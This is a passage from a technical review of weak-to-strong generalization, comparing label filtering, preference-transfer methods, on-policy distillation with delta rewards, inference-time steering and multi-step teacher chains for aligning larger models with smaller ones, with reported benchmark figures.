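- **Relabelling by the student.** A student that beats its teacher should produce better labels. The researchers let it relabel its training data, trained a fresh copy of the same model on the new labels, and did this twice.
- **Other losses.** One rewarded confidence without turning the student's prediction into a definite answer. Another trained the student only on examples where it was unsure.
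- **Probes.** The researchers trained simple classifiers on the student's activations and the teacher's labels. They used these classifiers directly, as a source of new labels, and as a filter that removed the 10% of examples where probe and teacher disagreed most. All three uses did worse overall than ordinary training on the teacher's labels.

The relabelling result suggests that if a chain improves on its teacher's judgements, the larger model at each step is a more likely cause than the relabelling.

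EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. It also warns that a method can help on one dataset and hurt on another, so developers would need some trusted answers to check whether a method has worked.

### Filtering the labels

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, had more success with filtering, partly because they used some correct answers. They trained a small network on questions with known answers to predict whether the teacher's label was correct, based on the teacher's internal activations at the end of its answer. The network then scored the teacher's labels on a different dataset, and the student trained only on the highest-scoring labels. On general-knowledge questions, 98% of the labels that passed were correct.

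The table gives average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The teacher for the OLMo2 students, OLMo2-1B, scored 43.1%, and the teacher for the Qwen3 students, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 52.6%. The unfiltered labels are a random selection of the teacher's labels.

| Student | No training | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
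| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Filtered labels and correct answers gave statistically indistinguishable results in five of eight teacher-student pairs, and filtered labels were significantly better in one. The benefit was smaller in mathematics. A Qwen3-1.7B teacher solved only 4.3% of the test problems, but its 8B student improved from 18.9% to 26.0% with unfiltered labels, 26.6% with filtered labels and 27.4% with correct answers.

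These figures also show that PGR can be high even when the teacher taught the student very little. The 13B OLMo2 student scored 74.7% with unfiltered labels, which gives a PGR of 0.83. But it scored 73.8% without any training, which would already give a PGR of 0.81. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained student instead of from the teacher. On this scale, the unfiltered labels produced only 12% of the gain that correct answers would have, and the filtered labels produced 96%.

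The filter worked on new datasets of the same type, but got worse when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. To use it in a chain, people would have to collect judgements they are confident about and hope the filter also works on harder questions. If the judgements were about values, people would also have to agree on which ones are correct.

### Training on preferences

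Assistants mostly produce free text, where one answer may be better than another without either being correct. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train on such comparisons without a separate reward model. Given a pair of answers, it makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a copy of the model from before training. Three methods build on DPO to pass preferences from smaller models to larger ones.

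Weak-to-strong preference optimization (WSPO) passes on the change that alignment made in the teacher instead of the teacher's answers. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, compare the small model before and after its own preference training and train the large model to shift in the same direction. For each answer in the training data, the loss is:

L = (1 / length) · [γ · log(student now / student before) − log(teacher after / teacher before)]²

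Each fraction compares two probabilities of the same answer. If alignment doubled the teacher's probability for an answer, then with γ = 1 the loss is smallest when the student's probability has also doubled. With γ = 0.5, the loss is smallest when the student's probability has quadrupled. Values below 1 therefore train the student to change more than the teacher did, and Zhu and colleagues found that such values worked best.

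On Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests, a language model compares a model's answers with those of a reference model to determine a win rate. DPO raised the win rate of the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher only from 2.4% to 4.0%. Using WSPO to train the 7-billion-parameter student, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on this small change raised the student's win rate from 39.7% to 49.6%, while applying DPO directly to the student left it at 39.3%. Even with a half-billion-parameter teacher that DPO hadn't measurably improved, WSPO raised the student's win rate to 45.0%.

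Qwen2-7B-Instruct had already been through its developer's own alignment training, whereas a student in a chain would start as a base model. Zhu and colleagues also tried a base model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Its score rose from 5.3% to 29.0%, compared with 10.7% for DPO. They then trained a base student directly on a larger change, the whole difference between the teacher's base and finished versions, but its score rose only from 7.7% to 9.3%.

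Zhu and colleagues say they can't explain why the student gains so much more than the teacher. They also say they did not consider safety or honesty when designing the loss. The student improved from 41% to 47% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, but avoiding these is only a small part of honesty. If the method amplifies what the teacher learned, it may also amplify unwanted side effects of the teacher's training. According to *Allspark* (2026), recent methods often transfer a learned change in a similar way, but apply it to answers the student writes itself, as in on-policy distillation.

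In multi-agent contrastive preference optimization (MACPO), the teachers also learn from the student. Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MACPO*, used three teachers with 7 to 8 billion parameters and a student with 70 billion. The method works as follows:

1. The teachers learn from good answers and then answer new questions. The student learns from what they write.
2. The researchers also train a negative version of each model, which produces bad answers. The negative teachers learn from bad answers in the dataset, and the negative student learns from them.
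3. For each question, the student trains on a pair of answers. The preferred one is the teacher's answer that the student finds least surprising, and the rejected one comes from the student's own negative version.
4. Each teacher trains on a pair in the same way, with the student's answer as the preferred one and an answer from its own negative version as the rejected one.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, for three rounds in the experiments.

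Lyu and colleagues tested the student on helpfulness and harmlessness, which are closer to values than most tasks in this field. Students trained with ordinary fine-tuning averaged 49.4 when scored by a separate reward model. The confidence loss didn't help, with an average of 49.1. MACPO reached 59.5 after one round, 67.4 after two and 67.9 after three. People preferred MACPO's answers to those of the confidence-loss student in 91% of comparisons on the helpfulness dataset and 69% on the harmlessness one.

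With only one teacher, the student got worse after the second round. It also did worse when the researchers stopped the teachers from learning. This last result is a problem for staged alignment, because people check M1 before it starts teaching. If M1 then learns from M2, it is no longer the model they checked, and it could pick up any bad habits M2 has. People would have to test the teachers again after every round.

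*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses the difference between the aligned and unaligned teacher to write better training answers. It scores each plausible next token by a weighted mix of how likely the token is under the aligned teacher and how much alignment increased its probability. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.4 both before and after alignment, while alignment raised token B from 0.1 to 0.3. The aligned teacher would normally choose A more often. With a weight of 0.7 on the increase, the method chooses B about twice as often as A. The student first learns to imitate the resulting answers, then trains with DPO, using these answers as the preferred ones and its own ordinary answers as the rejected ones.

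Averaged over Arena-Hard and a similar benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, a Qwen2.5 student with 7 billion parameters improved from 35.2 to 52.7 with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. A Llama 3 student with 8 billion parameters improved from 26.5 to 41.6. Ordinary fine-tuning on the aligned teachers' answers gave only 35.9 and 27.2. But the 3-billion-parameter Qwen teacher scored 37.8 after DPO, higher than its student's starting score, so it was not the weaker model on these tests. It is less clear that the method would work with a teacher whose answers are worse than the student's, because the DPO stage always treats the student's own answer as the one to avoid.

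WSPO's results were very different in the same comparison, with its students dropping to 25.6 and 18.1, well below where they started. The comparison used different models from those of Zhu and colleagues, and the result may also depend on the choice of γ. It is hard to say how reliable WSPO is until someone tests both methods under the same conditions and chooses their settings with equal care.

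## Letting the teacher score the student's own outputs

A student trained on a fixed set of teacher-written answers only practises continuing the teacher's text. When it writes its own answers, each token depends on the ones it has already written, and it has had no practice at recovering from mistakes that the teacher never made. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls training on teacher-written answers off-policy distillation and describes it as the most common method. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them.

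### One round of training

1. The student receives a question and writes an answer, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. The teacher reads the question and the answer. At each position, it calculates the probability it would have given to the token that the student picked.
3. Each token receives a reward based on the teacher's probability.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive reward more likely in that position, and tokens with a negative reward less likely.
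5. The updated student answers more questions, and the process repeats.

The teacher writes nothing and doesn't have to solve the problem. It also gives much more detailed feedback than a program that checks only the final answer, because every token gets its own reward. The plain reward is:

r = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. Averaged over the tokens the student might pick, the plain reward is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Plain on-policy distillation therefore trains the student to copy the teacher, as training on fixed labels does.

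### Rewarding what training changed

The delta reward replaces the student's probability with that of an earlier version of the teacher:

r = log(teacher's probability after training) − log(teacher's probability before training)

The training can be anything developers want to pass on, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics or training on human preferences. A penalty keeps the student close to its starting point. Zhu and colleagues' WSPO uses the same difference, but on a fixed set of answers.

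Suppose the student is working on a math problem and can continue with a guess, a long calculation, or a clever shortcut that is usually too hard for the small teacher. Reinforcement learning has taught the teacher to calculate instead of guessing, but hasn't changed how often it tries the shortcut. The numbers are invented.

| | Shortcut | Calculation | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
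| Teacher before training | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Teacher after training | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Plain reward | −1.61 | 1.39 | −1.10 |
| Delta reward | 0 | 0.69 | −1.61 |
| Student's target with the plain reward | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Student's target with the delta reward | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The plain reward discourages the shortcut only because the teacher rarely uses it, so the student would lose an ability that its teacher lacks. The delta reward for the shortcut is zero. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the delta target multiplies each of the student's starting probabilities by the factor by which training changed the teacher's (1 for the shortcut, 2 for calculating and 0.2 for guessing), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The student guesses less and calculates more, as the teacher learned to do, but keeps its shortcut.

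Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, give a more formal reason to use this difference. Suppose the teacher's training maximised some reward R, minus β times a measure of how far the teacher moved from its starting point. The best possible result of such training satisfies:

log(probability after) − log(probability before) = R/β − log Z

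Z is the same for every answer to a given question, so the difference ranks answers exactly as R does. Two saved versions of a small model can therefore replace a reward model, even if R is no longer available. DPO relies on the same identity, which holds exactly only if the teacher's training included this penalty and reached the optimum. However, the delta reward has also helped with teachers trained without a penalty.

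The delta reward can still pass on some of the teacher's weaknesses. If the small teacher kept getting the shortcut wrong, and reinforcement learning therefore taught it to avoid the shortcut, the student would learn to avoid it too. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) also note in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* that a change that suited a weak model may not suit a stronger one.

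The delta reward preserves the student's bad habits along with its abilities, which is a bigger concern for alignment. Suppose alignment raises a small teacher's probability of refusing a harmful request from 0.3 to 0.9, and the untrained student refuses with a probability of 0.01. The plain target is 0.9, but the delta target is only 0.175. Halving the weight of the penalty would raise the delta target to 0.82, but would also strengthen every other change the teacher learned. If the larger model can do something harmful that the small one never could, the small model's training had nothing to correct, so the difference may contain no useful signal about that behavior.

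### Results for 25 pairs of models

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, tested how the results depend on model size. They took Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and gave them all the same basic training in following instructions. To make the teachers, they trained a copy of each with reinforcement learning on 14,800 mathematics problems. Each teacher then taught a student of each size, for 25 pairs in total. The scores are accuracy on about 6,300 other problems, so the experiment measures skill and not values.

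In all ten pairs with a larger student, the student's best score was higher than its teacher's. This means little in some pairs because the student was already far ahead. The 14B student, for example, scored about 73% before the teacher was involved, while the 0.5B teacher scored 39.8%. Other pairs are better evidence, such as the one in which the 7B student started at about 61%, slightly below the 1.5B teacher's 63.6%, and reached 77.5%.

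The table shows how many percentage points the two largest students gained over their own starting scores.

| Teacher | 7B student, plain | 7B student, delta | 14B student, plain | 14B student, delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.7 | 13.1 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| 1.5B | 16.0 | 17.8 | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| 3B | 20.2 | 19.3 | 10.6 | 11.4 |
| 7B | 20.3 | 21.5 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| 14B | not compared | not compared | 14.5 | 14.6 |

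With the 0.5B teacher and the plain reward, the 14B student gained only about a third as much as it did with a 14B teacher. If the ceiling is the 87.3% it reached with the 14B teacher, its PGR is 0.80, but its PGR would already have been 0.69 before the 0.5B teacher was involved.

The delta reward gave a larger gain in nine of the ten pairs with a larger student. It helped most with the weakest teacher, adding two to four points to the student's best score. With larger teachers, the two rewards scored within about a point of each other. This fits the invented example, since a larger teacher has fewer weaknesses to pass on. Reinforcement learning on the student itself still beat every smaller teacher with either reward, so the method's main attraction is that developers can train one small teacher and reuse it.

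These are the students' best scores during training, not their final ones. With the smallest teacher, scores clearly fell after the peak, even though the teacher's rewards kept rising. Finding the peak requires correct answers, as it does with fixed labels.

The student's distance from its starting point, which developers can calculate without correct answers, could serve as a rough warning to stop training. This distance is the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ). Early in training, accuracy rose in nearly a straight line with distance. In every pair, either this steady rise or the run itself ended at a distance between 0.20 and 0.36. The range may be different for other models and tasks.

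### Predicting the student's score

Bao and colleagues fitted a formula that estimates the student's best score, G, before training starts. With the plain reward, it is:

1 − G = 0.97 × S^−0.30 × T^0.27 × (1 − G_T)^0.95

S and T are the sizes of the student and teacher in billions of parameters, and G_T is the teacher's score. For the 14B student and the 0.5B teacher, which scores 39.8%:

1 − G = 0.97 × 14^−0.30 × 0.5^0.27 × 0.602^0.95 ≈ 0.225

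The estimate is therefore 77.5%, and the student reached 77.7%. The close match is unsurprising because this pair was among those used to fit the formula. In a fairer test, Bao and colleagues left out every pair with a 14B student, refitted the formula and predicted the scores for those pairs, with a typical error of about half a point.

The last term matters most for choosing a teacher. Its exponent is close to 1, so halving the teacher's error rate nearly halves the student's. The exponent on T is positive, so if two teachers have the same score, the smaller one should produce the better student. Bao and colleagues checked this with the 7B student. It reached 77.5% with a fully trained 1.5B teacher that scored 63.6%, but only 73.8% with a 3B teacher from early in training that scored slightly higher, at 66.0%. The formula had predicted 77.1% and 74.1%.

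Size may not be the cause, however. By that stage, reinforcement learning had added about 25 points to the 1.5B teacher's score but only about 13 to the 3B teacher's, so the smaller model may have had more improvement to pass on. The other teachers with low scores for their size came from the chains that Bao and colleagues also ran, and their training also differed.

Despite this result, when both teachers had finished training, the larger one scored higher and usually produced the better student, until it was about as large as the student. Beyond that size, a larger teacher could make the student worse. The 0.5B student reached 40.8% with the 3B teacher but only 37.7% with the 14B teacher. The formula therefore treats any teacher larger than the student as if it were the student's size.

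These results all come from one model family, one subject and one run of each pair. The exponents could be quite different for preferences, where there may be no equivalent of the teacher's accuracy to put into the formula.

### Starting with the teacher's own answers

Developers often begin with ordinary fine-tuning on answers the teacher wrote, to bring the student's style closer to the teacher's before scoring starts. Bao and colleagues found that this leads to much lower scores when the teacher is much weaker than the student. They fine-tuned students on the 0.5B teacher's answers to 20,000 questions, in a single pass, then ran the full on-policy training. Compared with on-policy training alone, the best score was lower by 6.6 points for the 3B student, 15.7 for the 7B and 19.4 for the 14B.

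The fine-tuning itself caused the damage by lowering every student to roughly the teacher's score, a 32-point drop for the 14B student, and the on-policy training that followed didn't make up the loss. Training only on the teacher's answers, with no on-policy phase, was also worse in every pair. The difference was 28.4 points for the 14B student with the 0.5B teacher, but less than one point when teacher and student were the same size.

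Students trained on fixed labels didn't collapse like this in most earlier experiments. A likely reason is that a label gives only the teacher's conclusion, while a written solution also shows how the teacher works, and the student copies both. Checking the answers first may also help. Park and colleagues tested a method that fine-tunes an 8B student only on a 4B teacher's answers that a program has confirmed as correct. The method averaged 48.6 on three reasoning tasks, compared with 45.4 for reinforcement learning alone. The size gap between teacher and student was much smaller than in Bao and colleagues' worst cases, so the checking may not be the only reason for this result.

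A student that starts as a base model has to learn to answer questions before it can write answers for the teacher to score, which makes this method awkward for staged alignment. The smaller teacher's answers are the obvious training data for this first step, but they may be the worst choice if the gap between teacher and student is large. Bao and colleagues avoided the problem by training all their models on the same separate set of instruction data. In a chain, people would have to supply or check such data for models of every size.

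### Direct on-policy distillation

Feng and colleagues' method, Direct-OPD, is on-policy distillation with the delta reward and an automatically adjusted penalty. They tested it on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning had raised the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's score on the 2024 problems from 28.5% to 51.3%.

One student, R1-Distill-7B, started at 56.7%. The plain reward lowered its score to about 50%, close to the teacher's level, while the delta reward raised it to 63.1%. Qwen3-4B started 21 points ahead of the teacher and still improved from 72.5% to 77.6%. These results are better evidence than a student outscoring its teacher, because both students improved on their own starting scores with help from a weaker model.

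The method also takes less compute than running reinforcement learning directly on the larger model. Feng and colleagues needed about 320 hours on 32 processors to train the 7B model this way, and about 160 hours to train a 1.5B model for the same number of steps. Transferring the smaller model's change to the 7B model took another 4 hours on 8 processors. In this comparison, the transfer also gave better scores than direct reinforcement learning, whereas Bao and colleagues found that direct reinforcement learning always did better. The two groups used different models and training lengths, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

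The delta reward can be misleading when both versions of the teacher assign a very low probability to what the student writes, because two tiny probabilities can differ by a large factor without that meaning anything. This seems to happen more often late in long answers. Training on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer averaged 48.8% on two years of AIME problems, while training on the first 6,000 averaged 45.6%, even though it moved the student further in the teacher's direction. The best strength for the penalty also varied from pair to pair, and a higher reward didn't reliably mean higher accuracy. Finding good settings, like finding the peak, therefore requires known correct answers.

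Park and colleagues got much worse results from Direct-OPD. On three reasoning tasks, their 8B student averaged 37.8 with it, compared with 45.7 for plain on-policy distillation. They used the settings from Feng and colleagues' paper, which may not have suited their models. Their student also started far behind its 4B teacher, at 13.2 compared with 44.0, so it had a lot to gain from simply copying the teacher. The delta reward may be more useful when the student is already the better model.

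### Reverse distillation

Park and colleagues' own method, on-policy reverse distillation, lets the teacher influence how fast the student learns but not what it learns:

1. The student answers a question, and a program checks whether the final answer is right.
2. Reinforcement learning uses this result to calculate an update, a change to the probabilities of the student's next tokens.
3. The before-and-after difference in the teacher gives a direction for each token.
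4. The method splits the update into the part that lies along the teacher's direction and the rest. It multiplies the first part by up to 1.5 and leaves the rest alone.

If the update has a size of 4 along the teacher's direction and 3 perpendicular to it, the method increases the 4 to 6 and leaves the 3 unchanged. It also strengthens movement against the teacher's direction, gradually at first, so the student can move away from the teacher faster where the checking program supports it.

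With a 4B teacher, an 8B student averaged 51.9 on four mathematics tests, compared with 39.4 under either plain on-policy distillation or reinforcement learning alone. The student started at 26.0, and the teacher scored 38.7. The trained students' scores are averaged over five points during training, so they depend on how fast the student learned as well as on its final result.

The method is limited because it depends on the checking program. When all of the student's answers to a question get the same result, there is no update for the teacher to strengthen. This happened to a 1.7B student on logic puzzles, where most of its answers were invalid. Reverse distillation therefore looks useful only for passing on skills that a program can grade.

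Park and colleagues also compared writing styles, using 101 features such as punctuation and sentence structure. Students trained with plain on-policy distillation wrote more like the teacher, while those trained with reverse distillation wrote more like a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Park and colleagues treat this weaker resemblance to the teacher as an advantage, because they want the student to escape the teacher's limits. It could be a drawback for alignment if values transfer the way style does, which nobody has shown, because reverse distillation produced the most capable student but passed on less of the teacher's style.

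### Steering the larger model as it writes

Developers can also use the teacher's before-and-after difference without training the student at all. In emulated fine-tuning, also known as proxy tuning, two versions of a small model run alongside the large one. For every possible next token, the method calculates:

log(new probability) = log(large model's probability) + (1/β) · [log(small model after) − log(small model before)] + constant

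The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1 and the numbers from the earlier example, the large model would have a 0.52 probability of taking the shortcut, 0.42 of calculating and 0.06 of guessing. These values match the delta target, but the method recalculates them for every token and leaves the large model's parameters unchanged. All the models must use the same set of tokens, because the method combines their probabilities one token at a time.

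*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction. The large model writes several short continuations of its answer, the two small models score each one by the same difference, and the large model continues from the best few. Some experiments kept four partial answers at a time and tried four five-token continuations of each. The small models need only the text, so the large model can use different tokens or run on another company's servers.

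The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares answers to general requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The small models were two versions of a 7B model, before and after preference training, and they won only about 10% of comparisons. Their guidance raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9% and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%. This test is closer to alignment than the mathematics experiments because the small model had learned preferences. But the large models had already been aligned by their developers, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on a base model.

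*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) steers the large model only where it spreads its probability over many tokens. At those points, a separately trained value model scores the ten most likely tokens and makes the better ones more probable. Each score estimates how good the answer is likely to be if it continues with that token, rather than measuring a before-and-after difference.

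Hu and colleagues tested steering on harmful requests, general helpfulness and truthfulness, and scored the answers with a reward model. Steering between 20% and 80% of tokens usually gave the best results, and steering all of them sometimes made the answers worse. Harmful requests needed more steering than the others because the model's predictions were uncertain more often. Value models with 4 billion parameters also guided 8B and 14B models well, often by steering even fewer tokens. However, the value models were trained on scores from an 8B reward model, so the guidance didn't come entirely from smaller models.

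All three methods avoid training the large model. Developers can adjust the strength of the steering, replace the small models, or apply the same ones to a new large model as soon as it is ready. But they have to run extra models for every answer. Hu and colleagues estimate that using a value model as large as the main model at every token takes about ten times as much compute to generate text, which is one reason to steer only some of the tokens.

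Steering doesn't change the large model itself, which keeps its knowledge and any harmful tendencies, so anyone who runs it without the small models gets its original behaviour. Steering can only choose among continuations to which the large model already assigns a fairly high probability. In Hu and colleagues' tests, steered Llama 3 base models matched the developer's finished versions on safety but not on helpfulness or truthfulness, partly because the base models' text was less fluent.

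In a chain, a steered M2 can therefore serve as M3's aligned teacher only if its smaller helpers stay attached or developers train the steered behaviour into M2. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does something close to the second. It adds the difference between a stronger and a weaker small model to the student's own base model, uses the combination as a temporary teacher, and trains the student to match it. In Park and colleagues' comparison, this method averaged 49.2 on the three reasoning tasks, better than Direct-OPD's 37.8 but below reverse distillation's 60.8.

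## Choosing how many steps to take and how large

Each intermediate model in a chain adds a round of labelling and training. The main reason to use a chain instead of direct transfer is that small steps seem easier than large ones, and simple arithmetic makes the case for a chain look strong.

### The arithmetic

Suppose M1, M2, M3 and M4 have ceilings of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and M1 has reached its ceiling. In direct transfer, M4 learns from M1, and the gap between M1's score and M4's ceiling is 30 points. With a PGR of 0.6, M4 gains 18 of those points and scores 68%.

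Now suppose each step of a chain also has a PGR of 0.6, measured from that step's teacher.

| Step | Teacher's score | Student's ceiling | Gap | Gain | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 to M2 | 50% | 60% | 10 | 6 | 56% |
| M2 to M3 | 56% | 70% | 14 | 8.4 | 64.4% |
| M3 to M4 | 64.4% | 80% | 15.6 | 9.4 | 73.8% |

M4 finishes almost 6 points higher than with direct transfer, and its PGR measured from M1 is 0.79.

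The chain does better because each student makes up part of its teacher's shortfall. If r is the share of the gap that a step fails to recover (0.4 here), M4 finishes below its ceiling by:

10 × (r + r² + r³) points

This is 4 + 1.6 + 0.64, or about 6.2 points. M2 fell short by 4 points, and M3 and M4 each recovered 60% of what was left, leaving 0.64.

Direct transfer leaves M4 12 points short. The chain matches that result when r + r² + r³ = 1.2, which gives an r of about 0.61, or a PGR of about 0.39 per step. The small steps could therefore have a much lower PGR than the large one, and the chain would still outperform direct transfer.

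If small and large steps have the same PGR, a chain always beats direct transfer, and dividing it into more steps always helps. At a PGR of 0.6, six equal steps would take M4 to 76.7%, and twelve would take it to 78.3%. With enough small steps, M4 could get arbitrarily close to its ceiling. But on yes-or-no questions, M1's 50% is no better than guessing, and M4 can't learn the right answers from guesses however many steps there are, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

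One assumption is that PGR stays the same as the steps get smaller. This is doubtful because Burns and colleagues found that students copy more of the teacher's errors when they are closer to its size.

The arithmetic also assumes that a student trained on imperfect labels teaches as well as its score suggests, so that M2 at 56% is as useful as any other teacher at 56%. But the teachers in most single-step experiments had learned from correct answers, whereas M2 learned from M1 and copied some of M1's mistakes. In early tests with different kinds of artificial error, Burns and colleagues found that students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. The mistakes M2 copied are probably among the easier ones to imitate, since a model larger than M1 has already learned them, so M3 may learn them too instead of correcting 60% of them.

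### Chess, language tasks and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues tried chains on all three of their task types. In chess, they used three steps, with two intermediate model sizes between the first teacher and the final student. The chains had a higher PGR than direct transfer, especially for the largest students. As the gap between teacher and student grew, accuracy levelled off with direct transfer but kept rising with a chain. A chain was the best method they found for chess when the first teacher was a GPT-2-level model and the final student was GPT-4.

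Preliminary experiments showed only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues' explanation is that a chain helps where large steps do much worse than small ones. In chess, PGR fell towards zero as the gap grew, while in the other two settings it stayed about the same or rose.

The four-model example shows how well this explanation works for chess. If each small step has a PGR of 0.4 and the large step has a PGR of zero, the chain takes M4 to 68.2%, while direct transfer leaves it at 50%. The explanation also works for a task where PGR rises with the gap. If the PGR is 0.3 for each small step and 0.5 for the large one, the chain reaches 64.7% and direct transfer 65%, so the chain offers no gain.

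It works less well where PGR is about the same for every gap, because the chain is then still predicted to score higher than direct transfer. At the PGR of roughly 0.1 found in reward modelling, direct transfer would take M4 to 53% and the chain would take it to 55.6%. A gain this small could go unnoticed in a preliminary experiment, but there may also have been no gain because the intermediate models taught less well than their scores suggested.

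Burns and colleagues conclude that chains are worth investigating, but that simple chains alone won't be enough to align models much more capable than their supervisors. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) provides some further support for chains, reporting that a 7-billion-parameter student performed better with one intermediate model than with direct transfer.

### Teaching a persona through a chain

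Classification tasks can't show whether a chain passes on a way of behaving separately from the teacher's knowledge. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) used small models to teach a larger one to answer questions in the style of a pirate. The style doesn't affect whether an answer is correct, so they could score style and correctness separately.

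In their chain, a small model such as Llama 2 7B taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then taught GPT-4o mini. They compared this with a method that improves the labels instead of adding a step:

1. The small model answers a set of questions in the pirate style, with some factual mistakes.
2. The researchers put several of these questions and answers into the large model's prompt as examples, followed by a new question.
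3. The large model picks up the style from the examples, but answers from its own knowledge.
4. The researchers fine-tune the large model on these new answers, without the examples in the prompt.

When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon 7B answered in pirate style but wrongly named John Wayne. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given other pirate-style answers as examples, kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman.

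GPT-4o scored the final student's answers from 1 to 10 on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. Each cell in the table gives the content score, then the style score.

| First teacher | TruthfulQA, chain | TruthfulQA, refined labels | AlpacaEval, chain | AlpacaEval, refined labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.79 / 8.42 | 7.33 / 7.99 | 6.14 / 8.65 | 8.08 / 6.71 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.29 / 8.47 | 7.07 / 7.70 | 7.03 / 8.31 | 8.12 / 6.26 |
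| Mistral 7B | 3.12 / 7.87 | 7.07 / 7.85 | 4.59 / 7.30 | 8.26 / 5.74 |
| Falcon 7B | 2.88 / 4.49 | 7.58 / 5.70 | 3.19 / 3.66 | 8.20 / 4.10 |

With three of the four teachers, the chain passed on the style at least as well as the refined labels did, and much better on AlpacaEval. But it also passed on the teachers' mistakes. On TruthfulQA, the average content score was 3.8 with the chain and 7.3 with refined labels, although the final student was the same model in both cases.

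Somerstep and colleagues say that the chain somewhat limited the loss of accuracy, but still let the teacher's answers corrupt the student too much. They list no direct-transfer scores next to these figures, so it is hard to tell how much the extra step helped. As a substitute for the confidence loss, they also trained GPT-4o mini on two answers to each question, one from the small teacher and one of its own. This kept the content scores above 6, but no style score reached 6.

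Refined labels also have a theoretical advantage. In a simplified regression model, fine-tuning on a biased teacher's answers provably leaves the student with some error no matter how much data it has. Keeping the student closer to its starting point only replaces part of the teacher's bias with the student's own. With refined labels, the error falls towards zero as the number of examples in the prompt and the number of new answers increase. This result assumes that the large model can already produce the right behaviour and that the teacher's mistakes don't resemble some other behaviour.

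Both assumptions are reasonable when teaching a pirate style, but much less safe when teaching values. GPT-4o mini can already write like a pirate, and nobody wants it to learn the small model's facts. If the teacher is meant to change the content of the student's answers as well as their style, answers written from the student's own knowledge could leave out the correction. The confidence loss has the same weakness.

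Uzunoğlu and colleagues also prefer to work on the labels. They mention chains by Liang and colleagues (2024) among several training methods they call effective, but say such methods often need several teachers, repeated queries or complicated pipelines. Their filter does not change the training procedure, so developers could combine it with a chain.

### Chains in mathematics

Bao and colleagues also tested chains with on-policy distillation. In these chains, they applied reinforcement learning only to the smallest model, which had 0.5 billion parameters, instead of to a teacher of every size. Each later teacher was the best version of the student from the previous step.

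Five chains used the plain reward and three used the delta reward. The longest went through every available size, from 0.5B to 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B. Others skipped sizes, for example going straight from 1.5B to 7B. The table shows the students' best scores.

| Student | Score before distillation | Chain, plain | Direct, plain | Chain, delta | Direct, delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | about 53% | 60.4% | 61.4% | 64.5% | 65.3% |
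| 7B | about 61% | 70.0–71.3% | 72.7% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| 14B | about 73% | 76.8% | 77.7% | 79.4% | 79.9% |

Every chain did worse than direct transfer from the 0.5B model, and longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones. The differences look small because the students were already fairly good at mathematics. The plain chains lost 12% to 23% of the improvement that students gained from direct transfer, and the delta chains lost 6% to 8%.

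The 1.5B model scored 53.0% in mathematics, well above the 39.8% scored by the 0.5B model that taught it. But it was worse than the 0.5B model at teaching the 3B model.

To calculate PGR from these scores, we can use the score that reinforcement learning achieved at each size as the ceiling, which is 63.6% for the 1.5B model and 73.6% for the 3B model. The step from 0.5B to 1.5B has a PGR of 0.55. The step from 1.5B to 3B has a PGR of only 0.36, and the 3B student finished at 60.4%. If that step had also had a PGR of 0.55, the student would have reached about 64% and beaten direct transfer from 0.5B to 3B, which has a PGR of 0.64.

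A likely reason is that the 1.5B model's higher score came mostly from its size. It had learned more mathematics in its initial training than the 0.5B model, but the 3B student already had that knowledge and scored about 53% before being taught. The student lacked the effect of reinforcement learning, which the 1.5B model had acquired only from a teacher. Bao and colleagues similarly suggest that each step passes on only some of what the first model learned. This explanation also fits their finding that the smaller of two teachers with the same score teaches better, although the data behind that finding included the chains.

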